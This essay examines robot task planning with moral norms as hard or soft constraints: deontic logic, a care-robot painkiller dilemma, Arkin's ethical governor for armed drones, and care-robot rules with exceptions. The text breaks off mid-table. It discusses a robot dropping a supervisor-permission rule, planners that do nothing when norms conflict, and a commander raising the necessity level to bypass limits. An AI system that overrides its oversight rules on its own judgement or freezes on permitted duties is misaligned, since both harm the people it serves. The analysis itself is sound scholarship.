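# Moral Norms as Hard Constraints in Robot Task Planning

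## Norms, plans and hard constraints

In robotics and artificial intelligence, task planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The planner of a hospital delivery robot might return "go to the pharmacy, pick up the box, go to room 12, put the box down", and other software then turns each step into movements of the wheels and arm. An ordinary planner compares such sequences only by whether they reach the goal and how much time, energy or money they use. If the shortest way to room 12 leads through a room where a doctor is examining a patient, the planner will return that route unless the designer has specified the problem in a way that rules it out.

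A moral or social norm is a rule that makes an action or a state obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context. Examples include knocking before entering, not filming patients, and calling a nurse when someone has fallen. A designer can build such a rule into a planner as a hard constraint, which excludes every plan that breaks it, regardless of the plan's benefits. The designer can also make it a soft constraint, which a plan may break at a stated penalty.

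Compliance with norms is different from acceptability. A robot complies if its behaviour satisfies the norms as the designer encoded them, which a program can often check. Its behaviour is acceptable if people judge it right or at least tolerable. A robot that obeys the norm "never enter an occupied bedroom", and so leaves someone lying on the floor after a fall, is compliant, but few people would find its behaviour acceptable.

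### What a planner searches through

Many planning languages build on STRIPS, a formalism that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. In STRIPS, a state is the set of facts true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can perform it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A planning problem consists of an initial state s₀, a set of actions, a goal, and usually a cost for each action. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ together with the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that it passes through. The preconditions of each action must hold in the state just before it, and the goal must hold in sₙ. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

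*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses an earthquake example. The action "build shelter" has three preconditions: the area is secure, it is empty of people, and there is no report of a shock. The action lasts four units of time, after which "shelter built" is true and "evacuated" is false.

Designers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language of automated planners. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from a task such as "serve breakfast" and breaks it into subtasks until only executable actions remain. When an action may have several outcomes, the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the outcomes have known probabilities and the solution is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

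A hard constraint is a test that a plan's whole sequence of states and actions either passes or fails. A plan is admissible if it reaches the goal and passes the test. The planner compares costs only among admissible plans, so it never chooses a plan that fails the test, however low its cost.

### The form of a norm

To write such a test one needs to know what parts a norm has. The account that robot researchers have used most in this line of work comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and their co-workers. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that human norms share a general logical format, although people learn them flexibly and apply them by context. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), wrote the format down:

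N = D_C A

Here C is a context condition, A is an action or a state, and D is a deontic operator, which marks A as obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). The running example is a library, where being quiet (a state) is obligatory, yelling (an action) is forbidden, and reading is permitted.

Good evidence supports the context condition. In one experiment, 100 online participants looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, and typed what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Sarathy and colleagues took the seven prescribed actions named most often for each of eight scenes, and 95% of these came up in only one scene. For permitted actions the share was 84%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they cover only the most common answers to a handful of pictures. Still, a robot that applied one room's list of duties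 in the next would evidently get most of them wrong.

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) compare two ways to attach the context C to the rest of a norm: C → D(A), an ordinary "if … then", and D(A, C), in which the operator D relates an action directly to a context. They prefer to avoid the first because the "if … then" of classical logic has unattractive properties in reasoning about duties. One is that it is true whenever its first half is false, so "if the robot is on the Moon, it must sing" is true of every robot on Earth. This does no harm in a planner, because a norm should exclude nothing when its context does not hold. A second property causes more trouble, because "if C, then A is forbidden" implies "if C and E, then A is forbidden" for any further circumstance E. The prohibition therefore still applies in an emergency unless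 the designer has written an exception for it into C beforehand.

Human norms also come in degrees, which a hard constraint cannot express. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that English terms for norms range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required". They propose a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval for how well the evidence supports it. In their library, the prohibition on yelling has an interval of 0.9 to 1, while the prohibition on talking has 0.3 to 0.6, which amounts to "hard to tell". Someone must decide whether the planner should forbid talking, because neither the logic nor the search algorithm settles that. The decision directly affects whether people will find the robot's behaviour acceptable.

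### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from claims about obligation and permission. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, takes obligation as basic and defines the other two operators from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out:

Pφ = ¬O¬φ  (φ is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)

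Fφ = O¬φ  (φ is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

The usual interpretation of these formulas uses possible worlds. Relative to the actual world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. Oφ means that φ is true in all acceptable worlds, Pφ that it is true in at least one, and Fφ that it is true in none. The system assumes that at least one world is always acceptable, so ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ) is a theorem, which means that duties never conflict.

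This picture carries over to planning, with admissible plans in place of acceptable worlds. What is obligatory happens in every admissible plan, what is forbidden happens in none, and what is permitted happens in at least one. Only the last assumption, that an acceptable world exists, does not carry over, because two conflicting norms may leave no admissible plan.

The conditions are written in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states. "Always φ" is true at a point in a sequence if φ holds in that state and in every later one. "Eventually φ" is true at a point if φ holds in that state or in some later one. In a finite plan, the last state is sₙ, so no later states are considered. The three deontic operators then become conditions on a plan as follows.

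| Norm | Condition on the plan | Plans it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition of φ | always not φ | any plan that passes through a φ-state |
| Standing obligation to keep φ true | always φ | any plan with a state in which φ fails |
| Obligation to bring about φ once c holds | always: if c, then eventually φ | any plan that ends with the duty undone |
| The same, with a deadline of k steps | always: if c, then φ within k steps | any plan that is late |
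| Permission of φ, no prohibition in force | none | none |
| Permission of φ in case e, against a prohibition | "always not φ" becomes "always: not φ, unless e" | fewer than the bare prohibition |

The first two rows have the same form because Fφ is defined as O¬φ, so forbidding φ means making ¬φ a standing obligation. If a norm has a context, the condition includes it as a further "if", as in "always, if the robot is in the library, it is not yelling". Norms about actions need an extra step because temporal logic describes states. The designer can give each relevant action an effect that records it (such as "has given the drug") or check the list of actions directly.

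Prohibitions and obligations to act affect the search differently. Once a partial plan has passed through a forbidden state, no continuation can fix it, so the planner can drop that branch immediately. A partial plan can't violate "eventually φ" in this way, because φ could still occur later. On an endless run of states, the robot could therefore put off its duty forever without violating the obligation at any particular moment. A finite plan prevents this, since φ has to occur before the plan ends. But a robot that replans every few minutes can still put off the duty indefinitely, by repeatedly making plans with the duty as the last step and replanning before it reaches that step.

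Deadlines remove the problem. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum use the rule that a borrower must return a library book within three weeks. Shams and colleagues put a deadline in every norm and count it from the end of the action that triggers the norm. One of their norms forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock. If the detection starts at time 3 and takes 1 unit, the prohibition runs until time 7 (3 + 1 + 3). Another norm obliges the agent to stop distributing water within two units of finding poison in it.

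The last two rows of the table correspond to two senses of "permitted". An action is permitted in the weak sense if no norm explicitly forbids it. Shams and colleagues use only this sense, so their norms are all obligations or prohibitions. An action is permitted in the strong sense if a norm explicitly permits it, and such a norm can make an exception to a prohibition. For example, a rule against entering bedrooms, combined with a permission to enter when someone calls for help, gives "always: not in the bedroom, unless someone has called".

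A permission by itself excludes no plan in either sense. If the robot may recharge at noon, it respects the permission whether or not it does so. Pφ means that φ occurs in at least one plan in the admissible set, whereas a constraint tests each plan separately. A permission can therefore only leave the set unchanged or restore plans that a prohibition had removed. Malle, Bello and Scheutz reach much the same division from psychology: prescriptions generate goals for the agent, prohibitions stop the pursuit of a goal, and permissions only affirm goals that the agent already has.

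They also warn that comparing every step of every candidate plan with every norm the agent knows could quickly lead to a computational explosion, so the number of norms considered has to stay small. They suggest deploying the robot where only a few contexts occur and letting the current context's prescriptions guide the planning, since these are few and generally safe to pursue.

### The care robot and the painkiller

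*Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) gives the best-known example of a conflict between such norms, a short story about a robot that cares for a largely immobile person at home. The robot has a duty to keep the person's pain as low as possible and a duty to get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning, the person is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor but fails, perhaps because the wireless link is down. It has information that the painkiller would do no harm.

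Scheutz and Malle write the two duties as conditional obligations:

1. If the robot has no permission to give the drug, it is obligatory not to give it.
2. If the person is in pain, it is obligatory to give the drug.

The robot has no permission and the person is in pain, so giving the drug is obligatory and not giving it is also obligatory. The robot cannot do both. This fits their general pattern for a moral dilemma, in which A is obligatory (OA), B is obligatory (OB), and A and B are not possible together. The pattern is not yet a contradiction. It becomes one if we add either the principle of standard deontic logic that duties never conflict or the principle, which they trace to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". With the second principle, OA and OB give an obligation to do both, which implies that doing both is possible, but in the story the robot cannot do both.

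A planner handles the same story by comparing plans. In the easier case, the supervisor answers the call. Using costs invented for illustration, giving the painkiller at once costs 4, while asking first and then giving it costs 7, of which asking accounts for 3. Both plans relieve the pain. The first duty becomes "always, the robot does not give the drug unless it has permission", and the second becomes "whenever the person is in pain, eventually the pain is relieved".

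| | No norm | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 | Prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it at once | 4 | 6 | 9 | excluded |
| Ask first, then give it | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Planner's choice | at once | at once | ask first | ask first |

Without the norm, the planner returns the plan with the lower total, 4, and the robot hands over the drug. The prohibition excludes that plan regardless of its total and leaves the other, whose total is 7. Adding a penalty to the first plan's total has the same result only if the penalty is greater than 3, since at exactly 3 the plans tie.

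A penalty keeps the robot asking only if it exceeds the cost of asking, which changes. At night, when the supervisor takes longer to answer, asking might cost 10 instead of 3. A penalty of 5, which was enough in the morning, is then too low, and the robot stops asking at the hour when an unsupervised mistake may be most dangerous. A designer who uses penalties therefore has to foresee the largest saving that a breach could ever bring, whereas a prohibition can be set without knowing the costs.

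In the actual story, the robot cannot ask the supervisor, because that action has a working link as a precondition and the link is down. This rules out the plan with cost 7. Giving the drug breaks the prohibition, and every plan without the drug leaves the person in pain, which breaks the duty to relieve it. No plan satisfies both norms, so the planner returns none. The same conflict would arise with a working link if the robot had to relieve the pain in one step, because the plan that involves asking needs two.

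When the planner finds no plan, the robot stands by the bed and does nothing, which is one of the two breaches. An idle robot satisfies prohibitions but not duties to act, so a planner that gives up whenever norms conflict will in practice favor the prohibitions. Fisher and Hindriks write norms in linear temporal logic, and the weaker of their notions of compliance explicitly allows an agent to abort execution to prevent a violation. That is sensible for a robot about to drive into a forbidden zone, but in the sickroom it means letting the person suffer.

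Scheutz and Malle suggest one way to resolve the conflict. If "ought" implies "can", and the robot cannot obtain permission, then it has no duty to obtain it. They also let the robot drop the rule against giving medicine without permission, give the painkiller, and record its reasoning so that it can justify itself to the supervisor. But "ought implies can" does not justify dropping that rule, because the robot can refrain from giving the drug. It cannot both refrain and relieve the pain, but choosing which duty to drop requires some ranking or weighing of the two norms, which the principle does not provide.

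They also describe a dilemma in which a human orders the robot to do A, A will certainly harm someone, and disobeying would harm the person who gave the order. To derive the conflict in deontic logic, they need the principle that whatever necessarily follows from an obligatory act is itself obligatory, so that the duty to obey becomes a duty to do harm. Many logicians distrust this principle, which would also turn a duty to help an injured man into a duty that he be injured. A planner doesn't need it. It computes the states that A leads to, finds that they include harm, and rejects the plan because it violates "always no harm". It rejects the plan of disobeying for the same reason, so again no plan is left.

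Scheutz and Malle call for moral planning to use the deontic operators "as constraints on planning paths and decision trees", and they report first steps towards this in DIARC, the robot control architecture of Scheutz's laboratory. They extended its Action Manager, the component that executes scripts of actions, so that each script comes with a set of impermissible actions, which can vary with context. Before each action, the Action Manager checks whether that action is in the set. If it is, the Action Manager looks for a permissible alternative, and may call the task planner for a completely new plan. If there is no alternative, it calls a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, to determine whether omitting the action would be morally worse than performing it. If omitting it would be worse, the robot performs the action, which stays in the set for future checks. Otherwise the script fails.

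A second extension does the same for impermissible states. This suits the way people give orders, because it is easier to forbid letting a patient become dehydrated than to list every course of action that would lead to it. It is also much harder to compute, because the program has to find out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one. If it does not, the reasoning may never end, and Scheutz and Malle had no settled way to limit it. They give no measurements for either extension. The set of impermissible actions is a hard constraint in that the planner cannot include a forbidden action to save time. With the moral reasoner attached, however, a moral reason can override the prohibition.

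### Constraints that can be broken

Shams and colleagues argue for penalties on principle. In multi-agent research, imposing norms as hard constraints that agents cannot break is called regimentation. It guarantees compliance, but it also keeps an agent from breaking a minor norm when that is the only way to reach an important goal or obey a more important norm. Their planner therefore generates both compliant and non-compliant plans, and picks the one with the highest value of goals reached minus penalties incurred. In the earthquake example, a working hospital is worth 25, a survivors' camp is worth 18, and the penalty for failing to stop the water after finding poison is 10. If stopping the water means losing the hospital, the highest-scoring plan is to keep the hospital open and go on distributing poisoned water, for a net gain of 15. Presumably nobody intends this, and a higher penalty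 would prevent it, but the example shows that setting the penalty is a moral judgement, even though it looks like a choice of parameter.

Even a very large penalty is not equivalent to a prohibition. If some plan satisfies all the norms, a planner with penalties and a planner with prohibitions select the same plan. If no plan does, the planner with penalties still returns the least bad plan, while the planner with prohibitions returns nothing.

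A deeper objection is that a hard constraint is not a norm at all. Its clearest source is Meyer and Wieringa's work on databases. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum distinguish two kinds of statement a designer might make about the people in a personnel system. One is a hard constraint, such as that a person's age never decreases. The world cannot violate it, so a record that does is an error. The other describes what is only desirable, such as that a salary never decreases. Employers do cut salaries, and a database that could not store the cut would be useless. The system has to be able to record the cut and mark it as a violation. Deontic logic is useful, on their account, because it can express what ought to be so while leaving open that it is not. When a library book is late, for example, a special proposition marks the violation, and a further rule makes the borrower owe two dollars.

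In *A Functional Program for Agents, Actions, and Deontic Specifications*, Wyner (2006) holds that violability is the key concept behind obligation, permission and prohibition, and that a program should mark bad behaviour and reason about it instead of ruling it out. He explicitly declines to use deontic notions to filter an agent's actions, which is how a planner with hard constraints uses them.

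The objection also has a formal side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that obligation differs from necessity because whatever is necessary is true, but "φ is obligatory" does not imply φ. In a planner with hard constraints, the implication does hold for every plan the planner can return. "Obligatory" then means only "true in every plan the constraints allow", so the designer could write the temporal condition directly, without a deontic operator.

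The natural reply is that the constraint only restricts which actions the planner may select. The robot can still give the painkiller without permission, since the action's preconditions hold and the planner can compute its effects. If the preconditions failed, the robot could not carry out the action even if the planner selected it. The norm can also be breached after planning. A gripper may slip, a visitor may hand the patient the tablets, or the robot may wrongly decide from its sensor data that permission has arrived (deciding from such data whether a symbol in a norm is true is called grounding). A proof that the plan satisfies "always not φ" applies only to the planner's model, so it does not rule out such breaches during execution.

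The database examples also differ from robot planning in how much control the designer has. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum explain that the rule about returning books can be broken because the library has no control over the borrower. A robot's designer does control the plans its planner produces, and it would be strange to let the planner break a rule just so that the rule counts as a norm. I therefore see no conceptual obstacle to treating norms about the robot's own choices as hard constraints.

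 For norms about what other people do, Meyer and colleagues are plainly right, since no planner can guarantee them.

The reply doesn't answer one part of the objection. Suppose the robot has given the drug without permission, and its log records this. It now has to plan from a state in which the condition "the robot has never given a drug without permission" is already false. If the planner applies the condition to the whole history, every continuation violates it, including the one in which the robot calls the supervisor and watches the patient for side effects. If the planner applies it only from the present state onwards, the robot can act again, but its norms don't make calling the supervisor any better than going back to the charger. The norms lack a counterpart to the two-dollar fine, namely a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect because another duty has been broken.

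## The ethical governor: forbidding and obligating constraints on a weapon system

An early attempt to constrain a robot's actions with encoded norms came from military research. Ronald Arkin's Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army Research Office, worked on armed robots that would follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force on a given mission may or must use its weapons. Arkin set out the general architecture in 2007. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) then described a prototype of one component, the ethical governor. This program examines every lethal action the robot is about to take and either permits or blocks it. It is named after Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine running within safe limits.

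### Between the controller and the actuators

The robot's software has a deliberative part, which plans the mission, and a behavioural controller, which turns each moment's sensor readings into a response. The governor sits between the controller and the actuators, the hardware that carries out the response. Arkin and his co-authors describe it as a deliberate bottleneck, meant to force a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force.

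On every cycle, the governor begins with a grounding step, which turns sensor data, mission data and the proposed response into logical assertions, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". It then retrieves the constraints in force and tests them against the assertions. If the response fails, the governor replaces it with the null response, written ∅, in which the robot uses no lethal force. It also notifies the planner, which can then look for another course of action, and warns the operator of the possible violation.

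Each constraint is a small record. The one that matters most in the demonstrations protects cultural property:

| Field | Content of the record | What the field does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Prohibition | Sorts the constraint into the forbidding or the obligating set |
| Origin | Laws of war | Informs the operator and the planner |
| Activity | Active | Switches the constraint on or off for the mission |
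| Descriptions | Cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science, must not be attacked | Explain the decision to people |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target close to a cultural landmark | States when the constraint applies |

("Discriminated" means that the robot has identified what the target is.)

In the notation N = D_C A, the type field holds the deontic operator D and the logical form holds the context C. The action A needs no field because it is always an attack on the target. Because D is kept out of the logical form, the prototype can use propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) defend using a simple logic because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They think deontic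 logic would suit deeper reasoning in areas such as health care.

The record also shows that encoding a norm can change it, since the description protects buildings while the logical form protects anyone near one. The encoded norm is broader in that respect, so a robot that complies with it will sometimes hold fire when the quoted rule would not require it to.

The system stores the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. It stores the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory.

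### Both a missing prohibition and a present obligation

The governor allows an attack only if this whole condition is true:

S ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ R

S means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty to meet a threshold that people set before the mission. F₁ to Fₘ are the logical forms of the active prohibitions, and all of them must be false. O₁ to Oₙ are the logical forms of the active obligations, and at least one must be true. R means that the attack can be proportionate, so that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's military importance. The procedure runs only while lethal force is authorised, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.

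So an attack needs both the absence of a violated prohibition and the presence of an obligation. (One sentence in the 2009 report joins the two sets with "or", but the algorithm and the explanation around it require both.)

| | An obligation applies | No obligation applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prohibition applies | attack, if proportionate | hold fire |
| A prohibition applies | hold fire | hold fire |

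The system therefore has no weak permission for lethal force. In the table, prohibitions also override obligations whenever the two conflict, and the program tests prohibitions first. The robot with the painkiller could not resolve its conflict by doing nothing, because that left a person in pain. Arkin and his co-authors avoid this problem by treating the null response as always ethically permissible, though troops relying on the robot for protection might disagree.

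The term "obligating constraint" is slightly misleading. The governor examines only the lethal actions that the controller proposes, so if the controller never proposes an attack, the governor cannot detect that a duty to attack has gone unfulfilled. In a planner, an obligation excludes plans that leave the duty undone. The governor instead uses an obligation to let through an action that it would otherwise block. In effect, the obligation is a strong permission, an exception to a standing rule against lethal force.

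### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and his co-authors tested the prototype in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator, with an unmanned aircraft flying a set route. They deliberately used a crude controller that proposed attacking every enemy it had identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery.

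1. The controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor generates its assertions: the target is inside the permitted mission area, the robot has identified it, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark.
3. S is true, so the governor goes on to the prohibitions.
4. The prohibition on attacking outside the mission area is false. The prohibition on attacking near a cultural landmark is true, because both halves of its logical form hold.
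5. One true prohibition is enough. The governor blocks the attack without testing the obligations or proportionality, and it informs the planner which constraint was responsible.

Most people would presumably approve of the result, but it depends on the designers having classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. None of the constraints the report lists for its scenarios mentions funerals or mourners. If nobody had marked the graveside as a landmark, those constraints would not have stopped the attack, and the outcome would have depended on the obligations and the estimate of civilian harm.

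In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stands near a hospital, a full apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition covers the convoy itself, and the obligation "enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, so the governor searches through the possible ways of carrying out the attack. It discards any that would break a prohibition, estimates the civilian harm from the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It also checks a table of how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. The attack it approves spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

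These civilians are protected in different ways. The hospital is protected by a hard constraint, so no military gain could justify damaging it. The limit on harm to the apartment building rises with military necessity, which was too low on this mission to justify so much harm. For the people in the taxi, the governor only minimises harm. The mission had necessity level 2, which permits low collateral damage under the table. Level 1 permits none, so the governor would have held fire, because every available attack put civilians at some risk. Level 5 permits even high collateral damage. Arkin et al. describe the table's values as purely hypothetical, but someone would have to choose such numbers for any real version.

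Both runs ended as the rules imply. They show that the parts of the program work together on two hand-built cases, as a proof of concept should. The report gives no error rates and no comparison with human pilots. In both scenarios, the robot identifies its target correctly and has accurate information about the protected places.

That last condition matters most. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and they concede in their later paper that it is beyond the state of the art in most situations. Identification errors can make an attack either less or more likely. If the robot fails to recognise a soldier, S is false and it holds fire. If it fails to detect a hospital, the assertion "close to a hospital" never appears, the prohibition presumably comes out false, and the attack becomes easier to approve. The certainty threshold does not obviously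 protect against this, because the robot can identify the target with high certainty without detecting the building beside it.

It is unclear whether the US Defense Department ever meant to use the design. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers who hand in such a project get little or no feedback.

### A veto on actions and a search among plans

MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) reproduces the abstract of Arkin's 2007 report. Two of the options the abstract lists for such a robot are to suppress unethical behaviour after the robot has generated it, as the governor does, and to build ethical constraints into the behaviour from the start, as a planner with hard constraints does.

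For example, suppose a hospital robot has to take a vaccine from a refrigerator to room 12, and the vaccine spoils after 10 minutes outside the refrigerator. The robot must not enter a room where a doctor is examining someone. Going through the examination room takes 6 minutes, and going around by the corridor takes 9.

With a veto, the controller plans without the norm and takes the shorter route. The governor stops the robot at the door of the examination room after 4 minutes. Going back takes another 4 minutes and the corridor takes 9, so the vaccine arrives after 17 minutes and is useless. The robot has broken no prohibition, but it has failed at a task it could have done. A planner that excludes the examination room from the start sends the robot down the corridor, and the vaccine arrives after 9 minutes.

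Vetoing individual actions can also leave a robot in a dilemma. Suppose the robot also has a duty to deliver the vaccine before it spoils. Each step towards the examination room is permitted, so the governor allows them all, but once the robot reaches the door, it can no longer satisfy both norms. A planner can predict this conflict if its model includes the doctor.

The governor's designers were aware of the limitation. When the governor blocks an action, it informs the planner, much as the DIARC system can call its task planner after finding an impermissible action. But in the 2009 prototype, the aircraft carried on with its mission after a veto, so the simulation didn't test replanning. The search in the convoy scenario doesn't test it either, since it covers only different ways of performing the single action that the controller has proposed.

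A veto has advantages, however. It works with any controller, even one whose workings nobody can inspect, and Arkin and his co-authors note that it could be fitted to a purely reactive robot. It also tests the action against the latest sensor data, while a planner relies on a prediction. If a doctor enters an empty room after the robot has planned its route, a check at the door can still stop the robot. The two methods work well together, and according to the 2009 report, a deployed system would probably have an ethically constrained controller as well as the governor.

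### Can the laws of war be written as constraints?

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that the governor's computations don't address the hardest legal questions. A program needs a definition of "civilian" that a programmer can turn into code, and he finds none in the law. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The governor has a symbol for "target discriminated", but the difficult part of applying the principle of distinction (the duty to tell combatants from civilians) is deciding whether that symbol is true. Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems that nobody has built yet.

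Sharkey makes a similar point about proportionality. The "easy" problem is to choose the means of attack that does the least collateral damage. The "hard" problem is whether to attack at all, given the likely loss of civilian lives and the expected military advantage. In the convoy scenario, the program solves the easy problem by search but looks up the answer to the hard one in a table that its designers filled in. Sharkey overstates his case when he says the system has no inference engine, since the prototype included a logic interpreter written in Lisp, but his main point doesn't depend on that claim.

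Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects that the design confuses laws, rules of just war, terms of engagement and moral rules. The constraint records partly support this objection. The decision rule gives the same force to a boundary that a commander drew for one mission as to the legal protection of hospitals, because both are prohibitions. The origin field records the difference for people to read, but it does not affect the decision.

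Arkin concedes much of this. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists turning international protocols into a form machines can use, and telling combatants from noncombatants, among the "daunting problems" that remain. Part of his answer is to narrow the task through "bounded morality", which means keeping to moral standards only in the situations a system was designed for (Arkin, 2015). He would use such robots only for specialised missions in high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians, and not in counterinsurgencies.

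This reduces the identification problem, but soldiers also surrender and are wounded in wars between states. The governor's rule has a branch for these cases, in which the system notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Neither scenario in the 2009 report uses this branch, and Arkin considers recognising such people an unsolved technical challenge.

Arkin also argues that robots need only do better than soldiers. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin adds that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. The survey is good evidence that human conduct could improve, but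 it doesn't show that a robot would do better. That would require the robot's error rate under comparable conditions, which the governor's simulations don't provide.

Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, objects to the standard itself, which he says depends on a controversial and essentially consequentialist moral framework, one that judges conduct by its results. That framework is in some tension with Arkin's own design. The governor treats prohibitions, such as the one on attacking a hospital, as absolute whatever the benefit, but the case for deploying it depends on the number of casualties.

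Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would lack the human qualities that help limit the killing of civilians. Arkin prefers a moratorium until research has shown whether the technology can protect noncombatants, and says he would not oppose a ban if it cannot.

### Is a filter a moral reasoner?

Much of the argument over whether the robot is "ethical" concerns a companion program, the ethical adaptor, which Arkin and colleagues also describe in their later paper. The governor has no response to a breach that has already happened, and the adaptor is meant to provide one. After an attack it compares the harm that the robot observes with the harm that the governor had predicted. If the excess is greater than a set threshold, it raises a number called V_guilt, which human criticism can also raise. As the number rises, the adaptor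 disables the robot's weapons, the most destructive first. Above a maximum it forbids all lethal force until people have reviewed the mission:

if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_ethical = ∅

Here P_ethical is the set of lethal responses that the robot may still use. The test measures only harm that exceeds the governor's estimate. If the deaths in the taxi had matched that estimate, the test would have added nothing to V_guilt.

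Sharkey compares the adaptor to a thermostat. Suppose a care home owner turns down the heating to save money, and the authorities force him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The authorities have made a moral decision, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. In Sharkey's view, a number that switches off weapons at a threshold is likewise not a feeling of guilt, and "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name for the adaptor. He fears that words like "guilt" and "humane" will lead lawmakers to overestimate what the machines can do.

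Arkin answers that he never claimed so much. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he says that these systems have no moral agency, that a human must always bear responsibility for their use, and that a robot can meet his standard without the full moral faculties of a person. The paper on the adaptor likewise denies that the robot feels any guilt. But it also says that a robot which keeps strictly to the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion", so Sharkey's complaint about the language is fair. The complaint doesn't count against the mechanism, which works the same whether or not anyone calls it ethical.

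Matthias goes further, arguing that morality is more than correcting deviations from a reference action and that the governor leaves out conscience and dissent. The governor can block an attack that its records forbid, but it cannot object to the records themselves, the way a soldier can object to a rule of engagement he thinks is wrong.

He also argues that the steam engine comparison hides a conflict of interest that makes effective control impossible. An engine's owner wants its speed kept within bounds, whereas an army may want to fire when the governor would stop it. "Impossible" seems too strong, because an army that wants to obey the law could use the governor to catch its own mistakes, and the two-key permission makes it harder for one person to alter the laws of war in the governor's memory. But the 2009 report lets operators override a constraint through the field that marks it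 as active, and it describes no comparable safeguard for the level of military necessity. A commander willing to harm more civilians to attack the convoy could leave every prohibition in place and raise the necessity level from 2 to 5.

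## Care-robot rules with exceptions and duties that follow a breach

Each prohibition in the ethical governor is a single condition without exceptions, but rules for everyday care usually have them, and some of those exceptions have exceptions of their own. For example, a nursing home robot should normally open the curtains when a resident asks. If the resident is undressed, the robot should leave them closed and explain why. But if the resident is also highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

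Townsend and colleagues arrived at this rule in 2022 while developing a method for collecting norms for robots. In their method, philosophers, lawyers and experts in the field start from broad principles, list what the robot can do, draft a rule, and revise it until they have resolved the conflicts they find. The resulting SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) are in ordinary English, which a planner cannot use. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates them into propositional logic.

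### From "unless" to a formula

The awkward word is "unless". "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" is easily read as "the robot opens the curtains if, and only if, the user is dressed". Troquard and colleagues reject this reading with a test from the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker can cancel something that a sentence merely suggests, but can't cancel part of its meaning without contradiction. Someone can say that Ana will be at the meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add that from Rome she might join by video. So "unless she is in Rome" leaves open what Ana does in Rome. Following the logician W. V. O. Quine, they therefore define:

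φ unless ψ  =  ¬ψ → φ

In a SLEEC rule, the words "in which case" then settle what the first part left open:

φ unless ψ, in which case χ  =  (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

Applying this definition to each "unless" in turn gives one line for each relevant combination of circumstances. In the curtains rule, *a* means that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed, and *h* that the user is highly distressed. The robot may be obliged to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*), or to say why they must stay closed (*s*).

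| Situation | Obligation | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked, dressed | open | a ∧ d → o |
| Asked, undressed, not highly distressed | leave closed and explain | a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s |
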